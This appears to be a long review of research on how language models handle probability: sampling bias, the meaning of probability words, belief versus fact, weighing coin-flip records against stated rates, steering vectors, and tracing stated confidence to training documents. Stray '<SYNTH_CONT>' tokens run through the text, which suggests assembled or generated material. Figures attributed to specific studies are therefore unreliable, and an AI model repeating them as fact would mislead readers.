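Assistant models may favour some answers because they are common in training text. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. Gu and colleagues think models favour 7 and 42 because these numbers are common in training text, but they don't report how often the numbers appear there. Some preferences clearly have another source. When asked to choose at random among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", one model preferred "up", but it favoured "left" and "right" after the researchers reordered the list.

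The language of the prompt also affects a model's answers. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts and found that several models produced a fairly even mix of heads and tails in one language but strongly favoured one side in the other. The odds of a coin are the same in both languages, so the difference must come from training.

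Newer models still often fail to match stated probabilities. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 stated distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten of the models failed on all 15. The test is strict, and an error of about 4 percentage points is enough to fail when an outcome's stated probability is 70%. Some errors are far larger. When Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to inspect four computer servers with equal probability, it inspected one particular server only about once in 1,000 requests.

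### What number does "probable" mean?

Stating a probability in words adds a step, because the model has to map the phrase to a probability. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested this with 14 phrases, from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". They showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the person in the sentence thinks the claim is, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. They then put the same questions to ten language models.

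The researchers chose claims that readers cannot check. If Maria had said that Lima is likely to be the capital of Peru, a reader who knows this is true might give a higher number. Readers know nothing about Maria's boss, so the phrase is almost the only information they have. They may have a vague sense of how common it is to own two pets, but each phrase appeared with the same 60 claims, so such background beliefs affect all the phrases about equally and can't explain why "likely" gets a higher number than "unlikely".

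The main score for an answer is the percentage of people's answers to the same phrase that match it. Always giving the most common human answer scores 27.6 on average. A single person scores only 17.6, because people disagree about what the phrases mean. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than a single person, from 18.9 for GPT-4o to 25.4 for Gemini. These models gave typical human answers, but their answers varied much less than people's. The two weakest models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, did not consistently give higher numbers to more confident phrases.

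Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, updated the comparison with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave the models 11 expressions with no claim or speaker, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but tended to give higher numbers. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' to about 96.

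"Possible" was the hardest expression, with a mean of about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people placed it near 0 and others near 50. Some recent models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave consistent numbers for almost every expression, but their numbers for "possible" varied widely when the researchers also asked for an explanation.

Newer models differ most from one another in consistency. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching expression, then asked separately what number that expression meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B were off by 26.8 and 27.7 points, worse than the average error of 25 they would have had by always answering 50. A small model can therefore order probability words correctly but still use them inconsistently.

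Petridis and colleagues suggest that models learn this order from their training text. That is plausible, since even most of the small models share the order, but the study did not vary or examine any training text. There is more direct evidence for "may" and "must", which can express permission and duty as well as degrees of certainty. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) compared how seven models interpreted these words with the estimated mix of senses in training text. The models' interpretations followed that mix only when the test sentences lacked clarifying context, and larger models could use added context to override it.

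Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some English probability phrases but diverged when prompts involved gendered roles or Chinese contexts. Belem and colleagues caution that the Chinese result may reflect real differences in how English and Chinese speakers use these phrases.

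A model may also use these words differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions, then fitted new numbers to the expressions based on how often models' answers containing them were correct. The fitted numbers differed substantially from the human ratings. "Possible", for example, conveyed more confidence when a model wrote it than people would take it to mean.

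### What the speaker believes and what is true

Belem and colleagues repeated their experiment with 60 claims that readers could judge for themselves, made from right and wrong answers to easy trivia questions. They kept the phrases and the question the same. If a model reports only the speaker's belief, it should give "likely" the same probability whether the claim is true or false.

The models failed this test by a wider margin than people did. Their agreement with the human reference answers fell by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 for people. In the six best models, the average answer was 7.0 points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap depended heavily on the phrase, reaching 49.5 points for "possible" but only about 6 for "uncertain". This is probably because "possible" is so vague that readers rely more on their own view of the claim. On 400 further science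 claims, every model except Gemma 2B again gave significantly different answers for true and false claims, by 6 to 17 points.

The researchers were right to count these gaps as errors, but only because they asked how likely the speaker thinks a claim is, rather than how likely it is to be true. Suppose Maria says that Cusco is likely to be the capital of Peru, and a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that she is right. If people are three times as likely to call a claim "likely" when it is true as when it is false, her statement raises the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. That is a sensible answer to "How likely is it that Cusco is the capital?" A model that ignored its prior knowledge when answering that question would rate any claim as likely if someone called it likely. But the answer to "How likely does Maria think it is?" should be around 70%.

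Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, offer evidence that models confuse these two questions. They used a test from *Belief in the Machine* (2024), in which a user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. They tested ten open models on 500 true and 500 false claims, with 18 ways of expressing the belief.

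With "I believe", models were 28 points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain", so it doesn't simply grow with the speaker's confidence. With "I seriously doubt", models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. This fits the idea that they were judging whether the claim was true, since doubting a false claim agrees with the facts.

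Stating confidence as a number helped only some models. When the prompt stated a confidence from 0% to 80%, the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time on both true and false claims. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true claims hardly changed. But all ten models averaged only 57% on false claims at 80% confidence, so the five smaller models must have averaged 41% or less.

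The strongest evidence that models confuse what a user believes with what is true comes from changing the instructions. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check the facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". When they required fact-checking, it fell to 37.2%. For "I am 80% confident", forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy from 57.0% to 81.5%. The models could often report the user's belief when the prompt made that task clear, although they still got about one answer in five wrong. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models. Petridis and colleagues tested some of them but used no claims that could be true or false, so neither study shows whether those models still confuse the two.

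The opposite case is a model whose task is to judge the truth. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took false claims about the climate that three models had correctly labelled false and rewrote them in uncertain language. The models then stopped calling them false in about 25% of cases, and in about half of cases for wordings such as "it is believed that". Some of these changes of label are reasonable, since "Some people believe the Earth is flat" is true even though the Earth is not flat. The researchers therefore take no position on which label is correct for the reworded claims.

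They also asked each model to rate how often people make statements of each type, on a scale from 1 to 100. Statements with higher ratings were less likely to be labelled "false". A rating 10 points higher went with roughly double the odds of avoiding that label in the GPT model, but only 1.3 times the odds in LLaMA3. This might mean that models are less likely to label a claim "false" if it appeared often in their training data. But the ratings are the models' own estimates, not counts of training text. The wording of the statements could also explain the link, if models rate statements about what people believe as especially common.

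## A stated rate against a record of outcomes in the prompt

A prompt can include a stated chance that conflicts with the outcomes it lists. For example, it might give a coin's chance of heads as 20% and then list sixteen flips, twelve of them heads. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* concludes that flips in a prompt outweigh a statement of the coin's bias. But the researchers tested the statement and the flips in separate prompts, so their results show which affects next-token probabilities more on its own, not which has more influence when they conflict. Later experiments put both in one prompt and found that the stronger influence depended on the model and the question.

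### Statements and flips in separate prompts

The researchers took 50 openings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of heads and tails as the next word. With no other information, every model favoured heads. They then stated in the prompt that the coin lands on heads a certain percentage of the time. Base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%, whatever the stated percentage. Assistant models did slightly better, mainly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference.

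Other prompts showed flips of a biased coin instead of the sentence. As few as three flips brought Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities much closer to the coin's bias. More flips brought them closer, though a gap remained after 100. Captions for one experiment with the Pythia models mention a statement alongside the flips, but the paper reports no case in which the two disagreed.

The base models did not use the stated rate, which casts doubt on the better results that Jang and colleagues got from base models. Their base version of Llama-3.1-8B missed a 50/50 target by 5 percentage points and a 70/30 target by 15, and Mistral's base version missed by 11 and 3. A model that ignored the stated odds and always gave one option 60% would miss both targets by 10 points. Small errors on these two targets therefore don't show that base models follow stated odds.

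The word "Bayesian" in the coin paper's title also needs a qualification, because some models gave older flips less weight. The researchers showed models 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the last 50 from one with a 25% chance. Some models' probabilities almost exactly matched a formula that keeps running totals of heads and tails and multiplies both by a factor γ before adding each new flip. With γ = 1, every flip counts equally. With a smaller γ, older flips count for less, and the two totals together can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). The fitted γ was 0.88 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a cap of about 8 flips, and 0.47 for the assistant version, a cap of about 2. For Mistral 7B, the cap rose from about 3 flips in the base version to 11 in the assistant version.

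Giving older flips less weight makes sense when a coin's bias may change, as it did here. The experiment can't show whether models would do the same with a coin whose bias they know to be fixed.

### Four ways to convey the same proportion

Li and colleagues told nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters that a coin had an unknown but fixed chance of heads. They then conveyed a proportion of heads in one of four ways:

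- a *record* of up to 64 flips, written out as H and T
- a *summary* giving the number of heads and tails in such a record
- a *told rate*, in which a source reports that the chance of heads is, say, 0.75
- an *instruction* to assume that the chance is 0.75

The record of outcomes is frequency evidence, and the stated rate is an asserted probability. The summary falls between them because it gives the counts but leaves the reader to work out the probability.

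The researchers measured the probability that a model would continue "Next outcome:" with heads. They also asked the model for an estimate, usually of the expected number of heads in the next 100 flips, but in some tests of the chance that the next flip lands heads. An ideal observer would give the same figure on every measure. The researchers had only sampled answers from the three largest models, so for those they measured only the stated estimates.

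They varied the proportion of heads, usually between 25% and 75%, and calculated how closely each readout followed it. A slope of 1 means the readout moves one-for-one with the proportion, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't move at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slope for the continuation was 0.74 with a record of 64 flips and 0.01 with a stated rate. Going from 25% to 75% heads in the record therefore raised the probability of heads by 37 percentage points, while the same change in the stated rate raised it by half a point.

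The estimates showed the opposite pattern in the smaller models. The first three columns of figures are slopes for the expected number of heads in 100 flips.

| Model | Record of 64 | Summary of 64 | Told rate | Record of 64, question about the next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
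| Qwen3-32B | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Llama-3.1-8B would appear to ignore stated rates if it were tested only through its continuations, and to ignore flips if it were asked only for the expected number of heads.

The reversal is this clear only in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B's continuation followed the record with a slope of 0.45 and the stated rate with a slope of 0.38, a small difference. Gemma-3-12B's continuation sometimes gave heads a lower probability when the record contained more heads.

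In the larger models, estimates and continuations respond to more of the same evidence. The estimates of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B follow both a record of outcomes and a stated rate. Qwen3.8-27B's continuations also follow both, though they exaggerate the record, with a slope of 1.38. The evidence that larger models use stated rates in their continuations is limited, because Qwen3.8-27B was the only one whose continuations the researchers could interpret.

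A model's estimate sometimes follows the evidence more closely when the model first writes that evidence in another form. When Qwen3-8B counted the heads before answering, the slope of its estimate on a record of 64 flips rose to 0.96. When it wrote out sixteen simulated flips before its continuation, the slope rose from 0.27 to 1.03 on a summary and from 0.10 to 0.93 on an instruction, but barely changed on a stated rate, from 0.38 to 0.46. Explicit counting isn't necessary, since Qwen3.8-27B's estimate followed a record almost perfectly even though it counted the heads correctly in only 7% of cases.

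### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

A model's single draws also differ from its descriptions of a distribution when the prompt gives the whole distribution. Jang and colleagues tested ten versions of a prompt on GPT-4o, with five target distributions. Eight versions asked for one draw per call, including some that warned the model about its bias or guided it through a sampling procedure. Their average errors, measured by total variation, ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. The two versions that asked for a description, as a list of examples or as probabilities, had an average error of 0.03.

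Step-by-step sampling procedures failed because they relied on random numbers chosen by the model, which were skewed. In a separate test, the target probabilities were 50% each for options 1 and 5 and zero for options 2, 3 and 4. GPT-4o chose option 1 every time, so it avoided the excluded options but never chose option 5.

Descriptions could have an unfair advantage on subjects the model knows well, so Jang and colleagues looked at the 25 survey questions whose answers GPT-4o described worst. Its descriptions still had a lower average error (0.34) than the pooled answers of its invented respondents (0.49).

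They also found more direct evidence that assistant training causes the sampling failure. They took the difference between the parameters of a base model and its assistant version, then added varying amounts of it to the base model while keeping the prompt the same. In Qwen2.5, the average error rose from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%. Training a related model on trillions of extra tokens, mostly not instructions, did not cause similar damage. Assistant training thus impairs continuation probabilities but leaves another readout usable, so a poor continuation probability doesn't show that a model has failed to take in the stated chances.

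*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) tests how a reported outcome affects a model's predictions when the prompt also states the odds. The prompts said that a die was equally likely to land on any face. For a first roll, Llama-3.3-70B gave the faces nearly even probabilities. When the prompt reported one roll and asked for another, the model's probabilities shifted towards repeating that face or avoiding it, even though the stated odds made the earlier roll irrelevant. The other nine models showed similar patterns.

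Stated percentages can also fail to affect a model's choice of word even when the model can calculate with them. In one prompt, statistics about hospital staff implied a 15% chance that a worker had burnout and an 11% chance of anxiety. When a multiple-choice question asked for the chance of anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B gave the correct option, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. But when it had to complete a sentence naming the worker's most likely condition, it gave the word "anxiety" a probability of 99%. The best single answer was "burnout", so this error, unlike the one in the coin continuations, isn't a failure to spread probability over several outcomes.

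### How many flips a belief is worth

You can't tell from a prediction alone how much evidence is behind it. Suppose one observer has seen 48 heads in 64 flips and another has seen 6 heads in 8. If both began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, each predicts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips, which gives 0.74 for the longer record and 0.70 for the shorter. If both then see 16 more flips with only 4 heads, their predictions fall to 0.65 and 0.42.

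Li and colleagues call the current prediction a belief's *content* and the number of new flips it is worth its *weight*. To measure weight, they start with prompts that convey different proportions of heads, π, and add m new flips with a proportion κ of heads. They then fit the line

prediction = c + a × π + S × κ

in which a is the influence that remains to the old evidence and S is the influence of the new flips. The weight is

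w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer who has seen 64 flips and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 = 0.780 and S is 16/82 = 0.195, so w = 16 × 0.780/0.195 = 64. For one who has seen 8 flips before the 16, a is 8/26 and S is 16/26, so w = 8. An ideal observer's weight is therefore the number of flips seen before the new ones. Because w is a ratio, it stays the same if a model squeezes all its probabilities towards one half.

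A record of 64 flips and a summary of its counts should each carry the weight of 64 flips. The table shows the weight the models gave each one when they answered directly.

| Model | Record, expected heads in 100 | Summary, expected heads in 100 | Record, next flip | Summary, next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
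| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models treated the same 64 flips like 20 to 53 flips when they saw a record and like 9 to 151 when they saw a summary. Larger models were no more accurate. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models of up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. Llama-3.1-8B's weight of 65 for the summary is close to 64 only by coincidence, since it gave summaries of 8 flips about the same weight.

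Some weights are averages over different kinds of answer. When Qwen3-235B was given a summary of earlier flips, followed by new flips, and asked for the expected number of heads, it repeated the summary's proportion in 74% of its replies. Many of the other replies combined the old and new counts. A weight of 100 describes the average of these replies, but not how the model arrives at any one of them.

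Li and colleagues also checked the result without fitting a line. They paired records and summaries of 64 flips for which a model's estimates of the next flip differed by less than two percentage points, then added the same 16 flips to both. An ideal observer's estimate would end up 10 points higher if 75% of the new flips were heads than if 25% were. For Qwen3-8B the difference was 12 points after a record and 26 after a summary, and for Qwen3.8-27B it was 11 and 4. Qwen3-32B was the only model with the same difference after both, 10 points. The other five models gave different estimates for the record and the summary after the new flips, although their estimates had nearly matched before.

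Even the layout of the flips matters. When the sixteen new flips were on a separate line after a record of 64, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation followed them with a slope of 0.36, nearly twice the ideal 0.20. The slope was 0 when the same flips continued the record's line. In Qwen3-8B, the same change in layout reduced the slope from 0.71 to 0.08.

### When flips contradict a told rate

The weight a reader should give a stated rate depends on how well the observed outcomes fit it, because they change how likely the source is to be right. Suppose a source reports that a coin has a 75% chance of landing heads. The source has a 95% chance of being right, and otherwise its report gives no information. If 12 of the next 16 flips are heads, the probability that the source is right rises to 99%, and the reader still predicts heads with probability 0.75. If only 4 are heads, the probability that the source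 is right falls to about 1%, and the reader predicts heads with probability 0.28.

The weights that Li and colleagues measured are averages over both flips that fit the stated rate and flips that contradict it. A weight of 16 would mean that the stated rate influenced the estimate as much as the sixteen new flips did.

| Model | Told rate, expected heads in 100 | Told rate, next flip |
|---|---|---|
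| Llama-3.1-8B | no revision | 54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 288 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 205 | 23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 95 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73 | 17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.2 | 3.9 |

The told rate outweighed the sixteen flips in six of the eight models when the question was about 100 flips, but the flips outweighed the told rate in five when it was about the next flip. The two questions have the same answer for an ideal observer. Since the models' weighting depended on which one was asked, there is no general rule for whether flips or a stated estimate will carry more weight. Instructed probabilities were harder to shift, and none of the models revised one when asked about 100 flips, which is reasonable if the user has told them to assume it.

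Li and colleagues also put a stated rate and four flips that contradicted it in one prompt and measured the continuation. In Qwen3-8B, the statement had more influence than the flips, with a slope of 0.60 against 0.33. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slope on the flips was only 0.11. These results show that a few outcomes don't automatically override a statement in next-token probabilities. They are consistent with the larger effect of long records, since four flips are little evidence and the prompt introduced them as an example.

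Each stated rate came with a note saying that the source's past reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. Of the six models run locally, only Qwen3-32B used this note roughly as an ideal reader would. Its estimate followed an unreliable source's rate less closely from the start, and that rate also lost influence faster, keeping 45% of it after sixteen flips, compared with 83% for a reliable source's rate. Llama-3.1-8B made neither adjustment when asked about 100 flips.

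### What written reasoning changes

Most of the differences between records and summaries disappeared when Li and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reason before answering. When the models answered questions about the next flip directly, the weights were 17 to 30 for records of 64 flips and 16 to 107 for summaries. With reasoning, all the weights were between 58 and 67.

The reasoning text shows why. In nearly every case, the model wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. Its answer depended on the numbers it had written, even when they were wrong. In one example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. In 183 cases, Qwen3.8-27B's written counts implied a different answer from the true counts, and in 179 of those it gave the answer that its own counts implied.

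Even with reasoning, the models did not agree on how to use a stated rate, because it came with no count to add to the new flips. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used only the new flips. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, and Qwen3.5-122B most often combined the stated rate with the flips according to the source's stated accuracy. The stated rate ended up having as much weight as 3 to 9 flips.

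The strongest proprietary models in the study did better than the open ones. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both records and summaries of 64 flips a weight of 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off. Gemini 4 Argon gave them weights of 58 to 64 with reasoning switched off, although it still used some reasoning tokens on 5% of prompts. GPT-6 Sol, also without reasoning, gave records weights of 67 to 72 and summaries 39 to 49. The finding that larger size doesn't close the gap therefore applies to the open models. At least one leading model can weigh flips almost correctly without writing out a calculation, though outsiders can't tell from its replies how it does so.

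### Do models keep a count or read the text again?

Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no running count of the evidence and instead draw on the earlier text afresh for each answer. The weight of a belief would then depend on what the model recovers from that text. A record of flips and a summary of them would have different weights because the number of flips is easier to recover from some texts than from others.

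They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by hiding the first 48 flips of a 64-flip record from every position after the record. The model had already processed the last 16 flips with the first 48 in view, so a running count could have survived in the activations for those last flips. The continuation's slope on the record nevertheless fell to 34% of its former value, and the weight fell to 29%, from 14 flips to 4. Hiding the first 16 flips changed neither. This suggests that the model has to attend to the flips themselves. But the slope and the weight fell together, so the test can't rule out a separate store of the weight.

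In another test, the researchers copied activations from the last positions of a 64-flip record into an 8-flip record. If the model kept a running count at those positions, its estimate from the shorter record should have become harder to revise. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shorter record's weight stayed at about 2 flips, compared with 21 for the longer record. The test could have missed a count spread over many positions.

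A *steering vector* can change a prediction without changing the text. Li and colleagues averaged the activations for records with 75% heads, subtracted the average for records with 25% heads, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a 16-flip record. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this usually changed the continuation by about as much as real flips would have. Most of the change disappeared after sixteen new flips, with at most 12% remaining in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42–43% of the effect of a real record. A passage of the same length about a town library did not remove the change. These results fit the account, since no text supported the steered prediction when new evidence arrived.

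By contrast, after sixteen new flips, Qwen3.8-27B kept more of the change from steering at sixteen positions (40%) than of a real record's effect (29%). Three quarters of this model's layers carry forward a compressed state instead of attending to every earlier position, which might let a steered prediction persist. The study has no comparable model of the same size without such layers, so some other difference between the models could be the cause.

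Steering also suggests that a record and a stated rate affect the model's activations differently. Adding the record's direction hardly moved Llama-3.1-8B's estimate, just as real records hardly moved it. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, the direction for stated rates was about a fifth as large as the record's, and adding it moved their estimates by at most 12% as much as real stated rates did. So the part of the activations that changes with a stated rate at that point in the text is not enough to reproduce the rate's effect on the estimate.

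The evidence doesn't establish that models keep *no* count. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for 64-flip and 8-flip records differed in almost the same direction whatever the proportion of heads, so they contain some trace of a record's length. Adding that difference to a short record's activations left its weight at 3 to 5 flips, compared with 17 for a long record. The trace may reflect only the amount of text, or the model may hold information about length that it doesn't use when it updates.

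We also can't tell from this account which form of evidence a particular model will overweight. In direct answers, models often gave the number 64 far too much or too little weight, even though a summary states it outright, which should make it easy to recover. Before running the larger models, Li and colleagues recorded seven predictions based on the smaller ones. Their predictions that the question and the form of the evidence would matter held in five of six cases, but their more specific predictions about how the form would matter held in three of the eight cases they could check.

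### Conflicting evidence as a kind of uncertainty

A record of coin flips can truthfully contain both heads and tails, but when documents disagree about whether a bridge will close, only one side can be right. A model might represent uncertainty from such disagreement separately from ignorance or chance.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked for four kinds of uncertainty in activations: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. In a preliminary test, they used pairs of short prompts in which only one prompt induced a given kind of uncertainty, without naming it. They then translated the difference in activations into words. Conflicting evidence yielded words such as "controversial" and "contentious", while missing information yielded "cannot" and "unable".

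This suggests that the models distinguish a dispute from a lack of knowledge, but the test doesn't establish that there are four separate kinds of uncertainty. The researchers chose the categories in advance and built a direction for each from lists of words that express doubt or certainty. They then set the directions at right angles to one another, so the method itself produced the lack of overlap. They report that pushing activations along these directions made the models' answers to simple questions more hesitant and less confident. The directions therefore affect behaviour, but something common to all four could cause a general loss of confidence.

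None of the four categories covers a stated probability. A direction for conflict might respond to 70 documents that predict closure and 30 that deny it, but it may not encode the 70-to-30 split. Such a direction also doesn't establish how the model represents a single document that gives closure a 70% chance.

Conflict in a prompt may have little effect on a model's verbal confidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with different kinds of supporting text. GPT-3.5's average confidence was 85% with no text and 94% with a correct passage. When the researchers added contradicting versions of half the passage's sentences, its confidence was 95%, although only about 67% of the sentences now supported the answer. Its accuracy stayed at about 85%, so it was only somewhat overconfident and could apparently tell which sentences were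 correct.

When every sentence contradicted the original passage, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67% with no text to 57%, but its confidence fell only from 85% to 83%. GPT-4o's confidence fell from 93% to 88%. The study measured the models' answers, not their activations, so it can't show whether the activations represented a conflict that the answers didn't reflect.

### From prompts to training

All these results concern evidence in prompts. A model can't reread its training documents as it can its prompt, so the rereading account can't apply unchanged to evidence from training. In Treutlein and colleagues' coin experiments, GPT-3.5 did better after fine-tuning on flips than with flips in its prompt. Meinke and Evans put statements and conflicting examples into training and measured the resulting predictions, but not how many new observations it would take to change them.

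Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one copy of a model on examples that resemble evidence and another directly on the target probability, until both make the same prediction. Researchers could then give both copies the same contradicting evidence and compare how quickly their predictions change.

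## Where a model's stated confidence comes from in its training data

When a model answers a trivia question and then writes that it is 90% sure, it could have learned to write that number from two kinds of document. Some training documents are about the subject of the question, and the model might state high confidence because they agree on the answer. Others are on unrelated subjects but contain confidence language, such as a forum post that ends with "I'm 90% sure". A model that learned mainly from these might write 90% because people often write it after an answer, regardless of what the training data contains about the question. The experiment Li and colleagues propose would control the training evidence in advance. With a model that is already trained, researchers have to work backwards from the number to the documents.

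### Tracing a number back to documents

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried this mainly with the OLMo models, because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training text. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and then, in reply to a fixed request, states the probability that its answer is correct as a number between 0 and 1.
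2. A keyword search finds ten training documents that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request and the stated number.
3. The researchers score each document by how similar its loss gradient is to the gradient for the whole exchange.
4. They compare each of the ten content documents with each of the ten confidence documents and count which has the higher score.

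A *loss gradient* lists how much the loss on a text would change if each parameter changed slightly. A small training step of size η on a document d changes the loss on another text by about

change in loss on the exchange ≈ −η × ∇L(d) · ∇L(exchange)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the exchange more probable. The researchers use the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that documents with unusually large gradients don't dominate. The final measure is

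content-over-confidence ratio = pairs won by the content document / pairs won by the confidence document

A ratio below 1 means the confidence documents win more often. The researchers calculated the ratio for 4,817 questions from five sets. They searched the general text used in the first training stage (pre-training) separately from the data used in the later stages that turn the model into an assistant (post-training).

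| Assistant model | Pre-training text | Post-training data | Both | Pairs won by content documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

The pattern held in every question set. With both kinds of data together, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.32 to 1.56 for OLMo2-7B. The last column shows no large difference between the two kinds of document, even in OLMo2-13B. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

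The result also depends on how one summarises the scores. For OLMo2-13B, the highest-scoring document was a confidence document from the pre-training text for more than half of the questions, but the average score of its ten content documents was higher than that of its ten confidence documents. OLMo-7B also had a confidence document at the top for more than half of the questions, although its ratio is above 1. The researchers warn against relying on the top document alone.

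### How far to trust the ratio

Xia and colleagues recalculated the ratios after removing the stated number from the exchange, and got 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17, nearly the same as before. This suggests that the scores depend mostly on the rest of the exchange (the question, the answer and the fixed request for a probability), because a measure of what influenced the number ought to change when the number is removed. Xia and colleagues instead take the small differences as a sign that the method is robust.

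That request causes another difficulty because only the stated number varies in the search for confidence documents. The search should therefore return the same ten documents whenever the model states the same number. If a model mostly answers 0.9 or 1.0, thousands of questions share a few small sets of confidence documents, and the peculiarities of those documents could raise or lower the ratio.

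Shared wording can also favour a document at two stages. Keyword search favours documents that repeat the words of the exchange and misses those that express the same idea differently. The researchers then compute gradients only for the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's first layer. A text produces gradients only for the embeddings of the tokens it contains, so two texts with no tokens in common would score zero. Xia and colleagues correctly point out that these gradients pass through all the higher layers and therefore reflect more than vocabulary, but a high score still requires some shared tokens.

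The pre-training column has a more basic problem, which is that the OLMo 2 models may not have been trained on many of the retrieved documents. The researchers searched an index of Dolma 1.7, an earlier collection from the same institute. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens in OLMo 2's pre-training mix are web pages from a different collection, DCLM. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists five parts of the mix that do come from Dolma 1.7, mainly academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia, but they make up less than 3% of the tokens. Dolma's own web pages may also overlap with DCLM's. The post-training column doesn't have this problem, and it shows the same contrast between the two OLMo 2 models.

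Gradient similarity also only approximates the direct test, which is to remove the documents, retrain the model and see whether its stated confidence changes. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that related gradient-based estimates performed poorly in most settings. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates by retraining small models without sentences that contained a particular feature, such as a reflexive pronoun. Three methods, including gradient similarity, picked out training sentences that were relevant on average but often lacked that feature. A document full of confidence language might therefore score high because of something else it shares with the exchange, such as a question-and-answer layout.

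A low score for content documents is just as ambiguous. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that keyword search was better than gradient methods at finding documents that state a fact, but documents that don't state it can still influence the model's prediction. Xia and colleagues call their method a first step, and because individual scores are noisy, they use the ratio only for totals over many questions.

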